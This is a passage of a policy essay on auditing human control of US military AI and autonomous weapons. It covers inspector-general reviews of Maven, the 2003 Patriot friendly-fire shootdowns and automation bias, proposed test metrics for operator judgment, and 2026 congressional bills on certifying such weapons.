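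The question inspectors left open about buying AI has received less attention. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that parts of the Defense Department were already using AI but that there was no department-wide guidance on acquiring it, and recommended that the department write some. In a later review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the department require its officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the department agreed. It had already agreed in November 2021 to study what other programs could learn from Maven, so the later recommendation suggests that collecting lessons had not become routine.

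### The classified evaluation of Maven

By 2026 Maven was much more important than it had been when inspectors reviewed its contracts. In December 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the military, took over the part of Maven that deals with such images. In November 2023 Maven became a regular program with its own place in the defense budget.

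In September 2024, DoD OIG announced that it and NGA's inspector general would assess how effectively the agency had built Maven into its operations and supplied it to the rest of the department. DoW OIG issued the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the United States went to war with Iran. The report is classified, and the office offers no redacted version. The office's public list of open recommendations includes one for Maven, but shows only "Report is Classified" in place of the text.

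The other inspector general involved disclosed more. According to an unclassified summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made "significant progress" and had supplied Maven in line with department policies. Analysts and combatant commands had begun using it in operations. But NGA had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop next, standardising them and maintaining them. The inspectors recommended a documented process with milestones and a way for users to submit and prioritise requests. The summary does not include the agency's reply.

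The finding resembles the one from 2022, that Maven's earlier managers relied on unwritten procedures. NGA may well have had good informal procedures, as the earlier managers did. The summary also gives no error rates and doesn't explain how analysts check what the software has found, which is a more serious gap for human control. "In accordance with DoD policies" could include policies on human judgment, but the public can't tell which policies the inspectors tested.

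On June 29, 2026, the inspector general's office began a further evaluation to find out which AI recommendations are still open. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers five reports, including the 2024 evaluation and the one on Maven. Two of the others are about quantum technologies, and the last is a classified 2023 report on language software in intelligence agencies. The office does not appear to have published a result by early December.

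The list leaves out the 2020 audit, although two of the audit's security recommendations apparently still appear as open in DoD OIG's public record. One concerns monitoring networks for unusual activity, and the other locking up server rooms and keys. The inspectors may have left the audit out because the follow-up is about AI policy and these are ordinary security measures.

### How many reports tested human judgment?

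The public record includes eight reports on the department's AI, if the unclassified summary of the Maven evaluation counts as one of them. As far as their published contents show, none tested whether a person actually exercised judgment over a use of force. Five of them touched on related subjects:

| Report | Closest it came to testing human judgment |
|---|---|
| DoD OIG, 2020 | Noted that the department had adopted an ethical principle on human judgment |
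| DoD OIG, 2022 | Found that Maven staff regularly inspected the algorithms' performance |
| GAO, 2022 | Found that AI strategies did not fully describe the risks |
| DoD OIG, 2024 | Reviewed a voluntary toolkit for responsible AI as one of its documents |
| DoW OIG and NGA OIG, 2026 | Found that NGA had supplied Maven in line with department policies |

Two of the other three are GAO's reports on buying AI. The third is GAO's 2026 examination of ten AI projects, covered by NPR. It found that the department did not always follow its responsible AI guidelines. This examination is closer to actual practice than most of the others, but a project can follow a guideline on paperwork and still leave an operator too little time to think. The inspector general's civilian harm evaluation did not examine individual strikes either, and there is no public audit of the senior review.

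The inspectors had good reasons to start with governance. In 2020 many of the department's AI projects were still research, and nobody can draw a fair sample of AI weapons from a list when the people compiling it disagree about what counts as AI. But these reasons have become weaker each year. By early 2026 combatant commands were using Maven, and inspectors did not need a complete inventory to find it. They could have taken 100 targets Maven had suggested and traced what a person did with each one.

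The 2019 and 2026 evaluations of Maven are both classified, and either could include a test of human control. The 2026 evaluation is unlikely to, since its stated purpose concerned integrating the software rather than decisions to strike. In June 2026, DoW OIG also announced an evaluation of a classified program whose objective is also classified.

### What limits the inspector general

Secrecy restricts who can learn from an audit, and the Secretary of Defense can also block some audits entirely. Under section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the inspector general works under the Secretary's authority, direction and control on audits that need access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence and certain other national security information. If the Secretary blocks such an audit, which the law allows when necessary to protect national security, the inspector general has 30 days to inform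 Congress. The Secretary then has another 30 days to explain the decision.

An audit of human control over a real strike would almost certainly fall under this power, because the inspectors would need both the plan of attack and the intelligence on the target. The power has an obvious justification, since an inspector's questions could expose an operation in progress. A Secretary who uses it must notify Congress, which makes it awkward to use merely to avoid embarrassment. None of the public AI reports mentions a Secretary using it.

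The audit record contains clearer evidence of ordinary lack of cooperation. The notice of the follow-up evaluation cites the inspectors' legal right of access to any people and materials they "determine necessary". In 2020, however, the department's AI center did not hand over records the auditors had requested, so the auditors could not tell whether the center had met one of its first deadlines. Policy officials later refused the inspectors access to the tracking tool for the civilian harm plan.

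Inspectors also narrow their own work, as they did when they dropped the purchasing half of the 2024 evaluation. In April 2026, DoW OIG announced an evaluation of how the military services were following the counter-drone task force's rules on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons. In June it reannounced the project with a different objective and a new title about interoperability, or how well the systems work together. The original objective was closer to the question of whether people use these weapons under proper control.

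The office's independence depends partly on who leads it. Robert Storch was inspector general when DoD OIG published its AI evaluation in November 2024. President Trump dismissed him in January 2025, along with inspectors general at other agencies, and an acting inspector general signed the office's report to Congress for the six months to March 2025.

The AI reports show no clear effect of the dismissal. The same assistant inspector general, Randolph Stone, signed both the 2024 evaluation and the notice of the 2026 follow-up, and the office still published its critical report on civilian harm. NGA's inspector general, who has a separate office, reported no attempts by the agency to interfere with that office's independence between April and September 2025. But a leader who feared dismissal would probably not suppress a finished report, because many people would notice. Not opening a sensitive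 audit would be easier, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Hegseth has also changed how the department's inspectors general handle complaints. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, he said that people had "weaponized" the process, and promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeated complaints and long waits for a decision. The problem is real, because an unfounded complaint can hold up an officer's career for months. Most contacts with inspectors general also lead to no action. NGA's office received 4,089 contacts in the six months to March 2026, and only 143 of them, about 3.5 percent, produced a complaint or referral that it could act on.

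These changes apply to complaints about people rather than to audits of programs, but auditors often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. The sergeant who noticed that 15 operators had never practised calling off an attack can't sue the Army, so a complaint to an inspector general is one of her few options. If she has to give her name, and the colonel who signed the certificate also writes her evaluations, she may say nothing.

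## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: human control that existed on paper

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Trained people were at the controls both times. British and American investigators later reconstructed what those people saw, what they had learned in training and how long they had to decide. The published audits of military AI leave out this information. Patriot's software followed programmed criteria and did not learn from data, but its operators, like those of AI-enabled weapons, had to decide very quickly whether to trust a machine's output.

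### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It compares the object's flight path with stored criteria and checks for a reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that an object is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the current codes.

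John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that what happens next depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery can't fire until an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

The automatic mode gives operators few other ways to influence an attack. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer had little else to confuse with a target. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became confident in it.

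### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense and killed both airmen.

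The British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The rules of engagement did not prevent a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.
- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.
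- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.
- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes.

The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. US Central Command emphasised that fault. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but found the rules inadequate. An auditor who checked only whether operators followed procedure would have found nothing to criticise.

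The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because the British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, which on paper added a human decision, because the computer could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

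On April 2 the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to an aircraft carrier and died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

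The extra human decision therefore triggered the launch. According to Hawley, the director either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. Directive 3000.09 now requires controls that trained operators readily understand. A good test would be to ask operators what the weapon will do after a particular command.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Whether the reprimand was fair depends partly on how many other directors would have recognised the mistake and stopped the interceptor in time, which the Army could have measured in a simulator. The public waited more than 20 months for the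 investigation's findings, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Before the war, an official could have accurately certified that people controlled Patriot, since every battery had a crew who could stop an attack. Hawley writes that such systems had to be under "positive human control", but that nobody had clearly defined this requirement and officials considered it met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The law Hawley cites covers strategic missile defenses, so it may not have applied to Patriot, but the practice he describes would be just as worrying under an internal rule. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

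### What earlier tests had shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq. It called this "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same problem. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

Hawley reports that operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. This is the most important gap for anyone certifying human control, because a certificate that relies on people to catch a weapon's errors has to be based on measurements of how often they catch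 them.

False alarms were especially dangerous in Iraq because coalition flights far outnumbered missile attacks. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of the alarms would have been wrong. A crew whose training had consisted mainly of scenarios with real attacks would have had little reason to expect this.

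After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when Hawley's team helped evaluate new Patriot software in 2006, conditions like those in Iraq still led to friendly-fire incidents in the test. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software. Hawley writes that the request to release the software to units still contained the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly ignored these problems. His team had a stake in the matter because the Army had been slow to adopt its advice, but if he describes the request correctly, it was a misleading self-certification, written after a test had revealed the problems.

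### Trust in the software and the comparison with Aegis

Hawley describes Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Psychologists call unjustified reliance on a machine's output automation bias. Hawley mostly blames the people who designed the system, the training and the staffing, because they turned operators into supervisors of a computer without preparing them for the job. The Army's board of inquiry also faulted the training, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

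After 2003 the Army accepted that two people in a van should no longer make firing decisions alone. It tested a Patriot command post similar to the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which also use highly automated air defenses. A larger team can see more of the airspace and has more people who might object. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which studies both Army and Navy air defense incidents, argues that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

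But the Navy's record is too poor to treat Aegis as proof of good human control. The Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the strike group had left repeated IFF failures largely unaddressed and that its data network had been down for about three hours that evening. The battle watch captain did not order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report of the launch. In a summary quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy attributed the incident partly to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. A fully staffed command center helps only if its members have accurate information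 and are willing to contradict the captain.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments confirm that people follow bad advice from machines, but how much they do so depends on who takes part. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified simulated targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and it reduced accuracy by about 20 percent in both experiments. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified a target as a civilian than as an enemy, so bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

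In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group. Without AI advice, nobody chose person C. When the researchers said an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C, and those participants said they trusted the AI or thought it didn't make mistakes.

These figures may be too high for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

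*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested a task closer to the Patriot crew's. Cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public identified aircraft in ten scenarios. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence and whether the advice was correct. This design can separate trust in AI from a general tendency to follow advice. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

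Participants in the target and aircraft experiments made their own judgment before learning the machine's answer. The Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first and had little other information. They also believed a missile was coming at them, so trusting the computer seemed the safer choice. Both differences could make automation bias stronger in combat than in these experiments.

### What a test should measure

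The shootdowns suggest four quantities that testers could measure for any weapon that relies on an operator to prevent mistakes:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds from the first alert to the last moment when a person can prevent the attack | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most |
| Rejection of wrong recommendations | Share of planted errors that operators reject, and share of correct recommendations they reject | Patriot crews had not practised identifying false alarms |
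| Success in stopping an attack | Share of attempts that work before the weapon hits | Nobody aborted the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 |
| Performance when communications fail | The other three quantities, measured again without data links or working IFF | The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked communications equipment and one set of IFF codes |

Testers should report how often operators have too little time to decide, because an average can obscure these dangerous cases. If operators have 60 seconds in 90 trials and five seconds in ten, the average is 54.5 seconds, but the ten rushed decisions are the most likely to go wrong.

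Planted errors also have to be rare. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who expect a planted error every ten minutes will look more alert than they would on a normal night. Testers should use ordinary crews on long shifts and hide a few errors among many routine tracks, in a simulator or with the launchers disabled. An inspector could then compare the results with any minimum claimed in a certificate.

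### An operator who approves 98 percent

Commanders may be tempted to use an easier number, the share of recommendations that an operator approves. Suppose the software of the loitering munition recommends 1,000 targets and the operator approves 980 of them. That 98 percent could describe very different operators:

| Operator | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong attacks approved |
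|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Operator A makes no mistakes. Operator B stops 20 good attacks and none of the bad ones. Operator C never rejects a correct recommendation, but works with much worse software and misses four-fifths of the software's errors.

The reason is that the approval rate combines three unknowns. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the operator rejects, and *r* the share of correct ones the operator rejects. Then:

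approval rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

If *e* is 2 percent and the approval rate is 98 percent, *c* can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A high approval rate with a few rejections is therefore consistent with either a careless operator or one who is exercising judgment.

Testers can estimate *c* directly by planting errors. If they plant 50 wrong targets and the operator rejects 45, the estimate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 percent. They also need *r*, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error but make the munition useless. The number of wrong attacks also depends on how often the software is wrong in the field, so *c* alone can't predict it.

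### When automation prevents mistakes

Automation also saved lives in 2003. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Operators have too little time to manage every step of such an engagement, and Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation. An operator who distrusts the computer too much could let a missile through.

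People also misidentify targets without computer assistance. In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising an attack in Afghanistan in 2009 that wounded two American soldiers. Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all suggested that the targets were the enemy. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the final decision.

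These examples are a good argument for using software to check human judgment, as well as using humans to check software. Testers could find out whether this works by comparing how many friendly aircraft crews hit, and how many real missiles they miss, with and without the software. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but Hawley points out that the restriction also effectively removed it from combat. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them at areas Patriot was supposed to protect.

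## Rules proposed in 2026 and who would check them

Hawley complained that officials required human control of Patriot without clearly defining it. In June 2026, senators introduced several bills that would define human control of autonomous weapons in law. The bills differ most in who would certify a weapon and whether anyone else would check the certificate.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on June 4. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) on June 8, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a third bill the same day. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of Kelly's bill into the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Senator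 Elissa Slotkin made a separate proposal. The House draft would mainly require the department to update its own policy.

| Question | Kelly's bill | Schiff's bill | Senate committee's draft | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies? | DOT&E | Three senior officials at each stage; the Secretary for weapons already in use | Senior officials, as under the directive | Left to the updated policy |
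| On what evidence? | Realistic tests, including a simulated enemy attack | Demonstrations, test results and legal reviews | Tests against criteria in the text | Left to the updated policy |
| Who checks? | Nobody besides DOT&E | DOT&E, for weapons under its oversight | DOT&E | Nobody named |
| What is exempt or waivable? | Weapons under human supervision; no waiver | Many defensive weapons, among others; no waiver | Existing waiver not addressed | Left to the updated policy |
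| What follows from a false certificate? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | No penalty reported | No penalty reported |

### Kelly's bill: the testers certify

Under Kelly's bill, the department could not field an autonomous weapon that works without human supervision until DOT&E had certified it. This would give DOT&E a veto, which it now lacks, over one class of weapons.

The bill would require strong evidence for the certificate. An independent red team would try to jam the weapon, deceive it with false signals and cut its communications under realistic conditions. DOT&E would have to verify that the weapon meets the department's reliability standards, and test it again after any significant software update or change in its surroundings. A retest could catch failures like those on the F-35, where functions that worked in earlier software stopped working. But the bill doesn't specify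 who decides whether an update is significant. If the owner decides, the office responsible for the loitering munition could describe the addition of truck recognition as a minor change.

DOT&E would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months, with benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. These benchmarks could give auditors a number to check a certificate against, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

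The bill's main weakness is that the certificate covers only weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". Testing what a weapon is capable of is stricter than the directive's test of what its owner intends, because deleting the munition's search mode from the manual would no longer be enough to avoid review. However, if an operator watches the search on a video link and can call off the attack, the Army could argue that the munition is supervised and needs no certificate. Kelly's bill also states that it does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of the design. Patriot fits that description, and its crews were supervising it when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

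The bill's standard, "ultimate human responsibility", includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a use of force, but several design requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design". Without that qualifier, the bill would ban weapons that armies have used for decades, because many missiles can't be recalled after launch. However, a manufacturer could leave out a munition's radio link to save money and then argue that an order to stop is not appropriate to the design.

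Making DOT&E the certifier would also make it less independent. The office can criticise a service's claims freely because its director hasn't signed them. If DOT&E certified the munition and it then hit a bus, the director would have a reason to defend the certificate. DOT&E would still be a better certifier than the program office, because DOT&E's staff see what soldiers can do with the weapon. But it would take on this work after losing about half its civilian positions.

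### Schiff's bill: the senior review in law

Schiff's bill would mostly turn the directive's senior review into law. The same officials would verify similar findings before development and before fielding, so the department would still certify itself. But it could no longer weaken the review by rewriting the directive. The bill also refers to the department's AI ethics principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, so later revisions could not loosen the requirement.

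It would fix several problems with the existing review:

- A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it lacked the capability to work autonomously, so the munition could not qualify while the search mode remained in its software.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships would lose their exemption if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The owner would have to show that such a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians.
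- Testing would be compulsory on every purchasing route, whether or not the weapon was on DOT&E's oversight list, and would have to include realistic civilian activity.

Yet Schiff's bill leaves the most useful test of human control optional. Under the bill, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the software's recommendations. A program office could still assume, as the Army did with Patriot, that crews will catch the computer's mistakes.

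The bill would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, so an auditor would know whom to question. But the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the battlefield. The commander is supposed to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", but a distant general could hardly check every target the munition selects. Naming the officer who approved the attack would be more useful to an auditor.

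Another rule would allow unmanned weapons that lose contact with their operators to attack targets a person had already selected, but not to choose new ones. Testers could check this easily by cutting the radio link. The rule would also be one of the most contested, because an enemy could disable a munition's search mode by jamming the link, just when soldiers might need it most. Supporters answer that nobody can call off a mistaken attack once the link is gone.

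### Exceptions and a costly confession

A second list of exceptions in Schiff's bill exempts mines, cyber capabilities and software that only identifies potential targets from most of the bill's requirements, though not from its testing rules. Exempting the target-identification software is a serious omission, because a strike can go wrong when a target is mislabelled long before anybody launches a weapon, as happened in the school strike in Minab.

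Another exception covers defensive weapons that have too little time for a person to approve each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The bill lists two categories: systems used only against incoming munitions, and "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant defenses against drones, but the text can be read as exempting drones themselves. The condition about death or serious injury would rule out a munition that attacks crewed tanks, but an office with a drone meant to ram other drones could argue that the exception applies.

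The Secretary would have about a year after enactment to review weapons already in use and attest in writing which ones comply. The military would have to "immediately" stop using any weapon without that attestation. This is the strictest consequence in any of the proposals, but it depends on the Secretary honestly admitting when they cannot attest to a weapon's compliance. The bill specifies no consequence for wrongly attesting that a weapon complies, and soldiers would keep using that weapon.

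The bill is also inconsistent about what happens after an admission of non-compliance. It orders an immediate stop, but the same paragraph says the Secretary's plan for fixing the weapon may include a justification for its "continued use". The twice-yearly reports to Congress would also list the reasons for keeping such weapons in the field. A Secretary might treat these passages as permission to continue, which would make them much like a waiver without a time limit.

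### The defense bill

The Arms Control Association describes the Senate committee's text as an attempt to add detail to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The text would put the existing senior review into law and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

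The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, so the committee was not trying to restrain such weapons in general. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would still decide which levels are appropriate for its own weapons.

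Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so the waiver might not survive. Officials normally can't excuse themselves from a law unless Congress lets them. If the waiver lapsed, an Army commander with an urgent need would have no legal way to admit that a weapon had skipped the review, and would be under more pressure to sign an inaccurate certificate. A better rule would keep the waiver but limit how long it lasts. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the department at least tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and report regularly on waivers with no end date.

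The House draft would give the department a year to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in Trump's June memorandum. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The draft is less prescriptive than the Senate text and would leave the department to write the standard it certifies its weapons against.

The Senate's attempt to take up its bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on July 14 (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It replaces both drafts, so they are evidence of what each chamber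 wanted, not of what the military will have to obey.

The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Both subjects became contentious after the 2025 cuts and the removal of old reports from DOT&E's website. Other sections cover standards for autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and an alternative testing pathway for selected programs.

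### A command that would test what it uses

The Senate committee also proposed a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Reports differ on how firm the proposal was. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that the bill would create the command, whereas Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* says the bill permits the Pentagon to create it.

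The command would both use autonomous weapons and test them. According to the Arms Control Association, the command's duties would include training, doctrine and, through other commands, the use of these systems in operations. The command's head would also be the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The commander could buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment, in contracts of up to $20 million each.

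This is reasonable in some respects, because the people who will fight with a drone have good reason to find its faults and can repeat a test within days if the enemy changes its jamming. The services also run their own operational tests already. But the command's budget and influence would depend on the success of autonomous weapons, and its testers would work for the general promoting those weapons. Congress created DOT&E in response to a similar conflict of interest. The risk would be smaller if DOT&E had to approve every test plan and received the raw data.

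The department is already setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command, which could decide which of its own weapons need the senior review. If Congress also gave this command the testing role from the Senate draft, one organisation could exempt a loitering munition from review, run its operational test and then send it into combat. Outsiders would find it hard to discover a false certificate, because the command would hold nearly all of the evidence.

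### No role for the auditors

Neither Kelly's bill nor Schiff's bill mentions the inspector general or GAO. Both offices could still audit a certificate under their general powers, but neither has published an audit of the senior review.

The Senate draft does provide for independent checks on less dangerous matters. According to PolicyRisk, it would freeze certain funds for buying commercial products until the Secretary certified that new guidance was in place, and GAO would then have to review a sample of the department's decisions. After a failed inspection, families in privatised military housing could withhold their housing allowance until an independent inspector certified the repairs. PolicyRisk's summary lists an extra $27 million for the inspector general's office but doesn't connect it to autonomous weapons.

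The proposals would at least give auditors better evidence. Kelly's and Schiff's bills both require records of target data, the software's reasoning and the operator's actions, detailed enough for someone to review an attack afterwards. Kelly's requires this only as far as practicable. Schiff's also requires that cleared department staff be able to audit a weapon's technology and data. Those staff could include the inspector general's but not GAO's.

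Kelly, Schiff and the Senate committee also want a central record of incidents. Kelly's version, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would include near misses and cases in which the software chose a target against the commander's intentions, even if no attack followed. These reports could help investigators estimate how often the software is wrong in the field, which tests with planted errors can't measure. But the count would depend on units reporting their own mistakes. The two congressional briefings a year would be classified.

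The sergeant who noticed the 15 untrained operators would benefit more directly. Kelly's bill would give operators a way to report doubts about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. Schiff's bill would allow anonymous complaints "when appropriate", whereas Hegseth has promised to end them. However, the confidentiality rule in Schiff's bill does not cover "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant misconduct by the person complaining, but the sergeant could reasonably worry that she would lose the protection if she reported a false certificate.

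### Arguments for and against a law

Supporters want rules that don't depend on who runs the Pentagon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force as the military uses AI more. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that the defense bill should protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. A law would also give auditors a more stable standard, since the department could not change it shortly before an inspection.

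The main objections are that a law could slow the military down and that a bad law would be hard to correct. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be true of a cheap drone that soldiers urgently need, and a detailed law might be obsolete within a few years. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive law could expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. This would remove obsolete rules, but it would also give opponents regular chances to let the whole law lapse.

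Speed is a much weaker objection to auditing. Requiring GAO to examine ten certificates a year, after the weapons were in the field, would not delay their deployment.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Other countries also rely on their own officials to judge new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific military target. China and Russia have joined, but the United States has not. The Defense Department reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews for autonomous ones.

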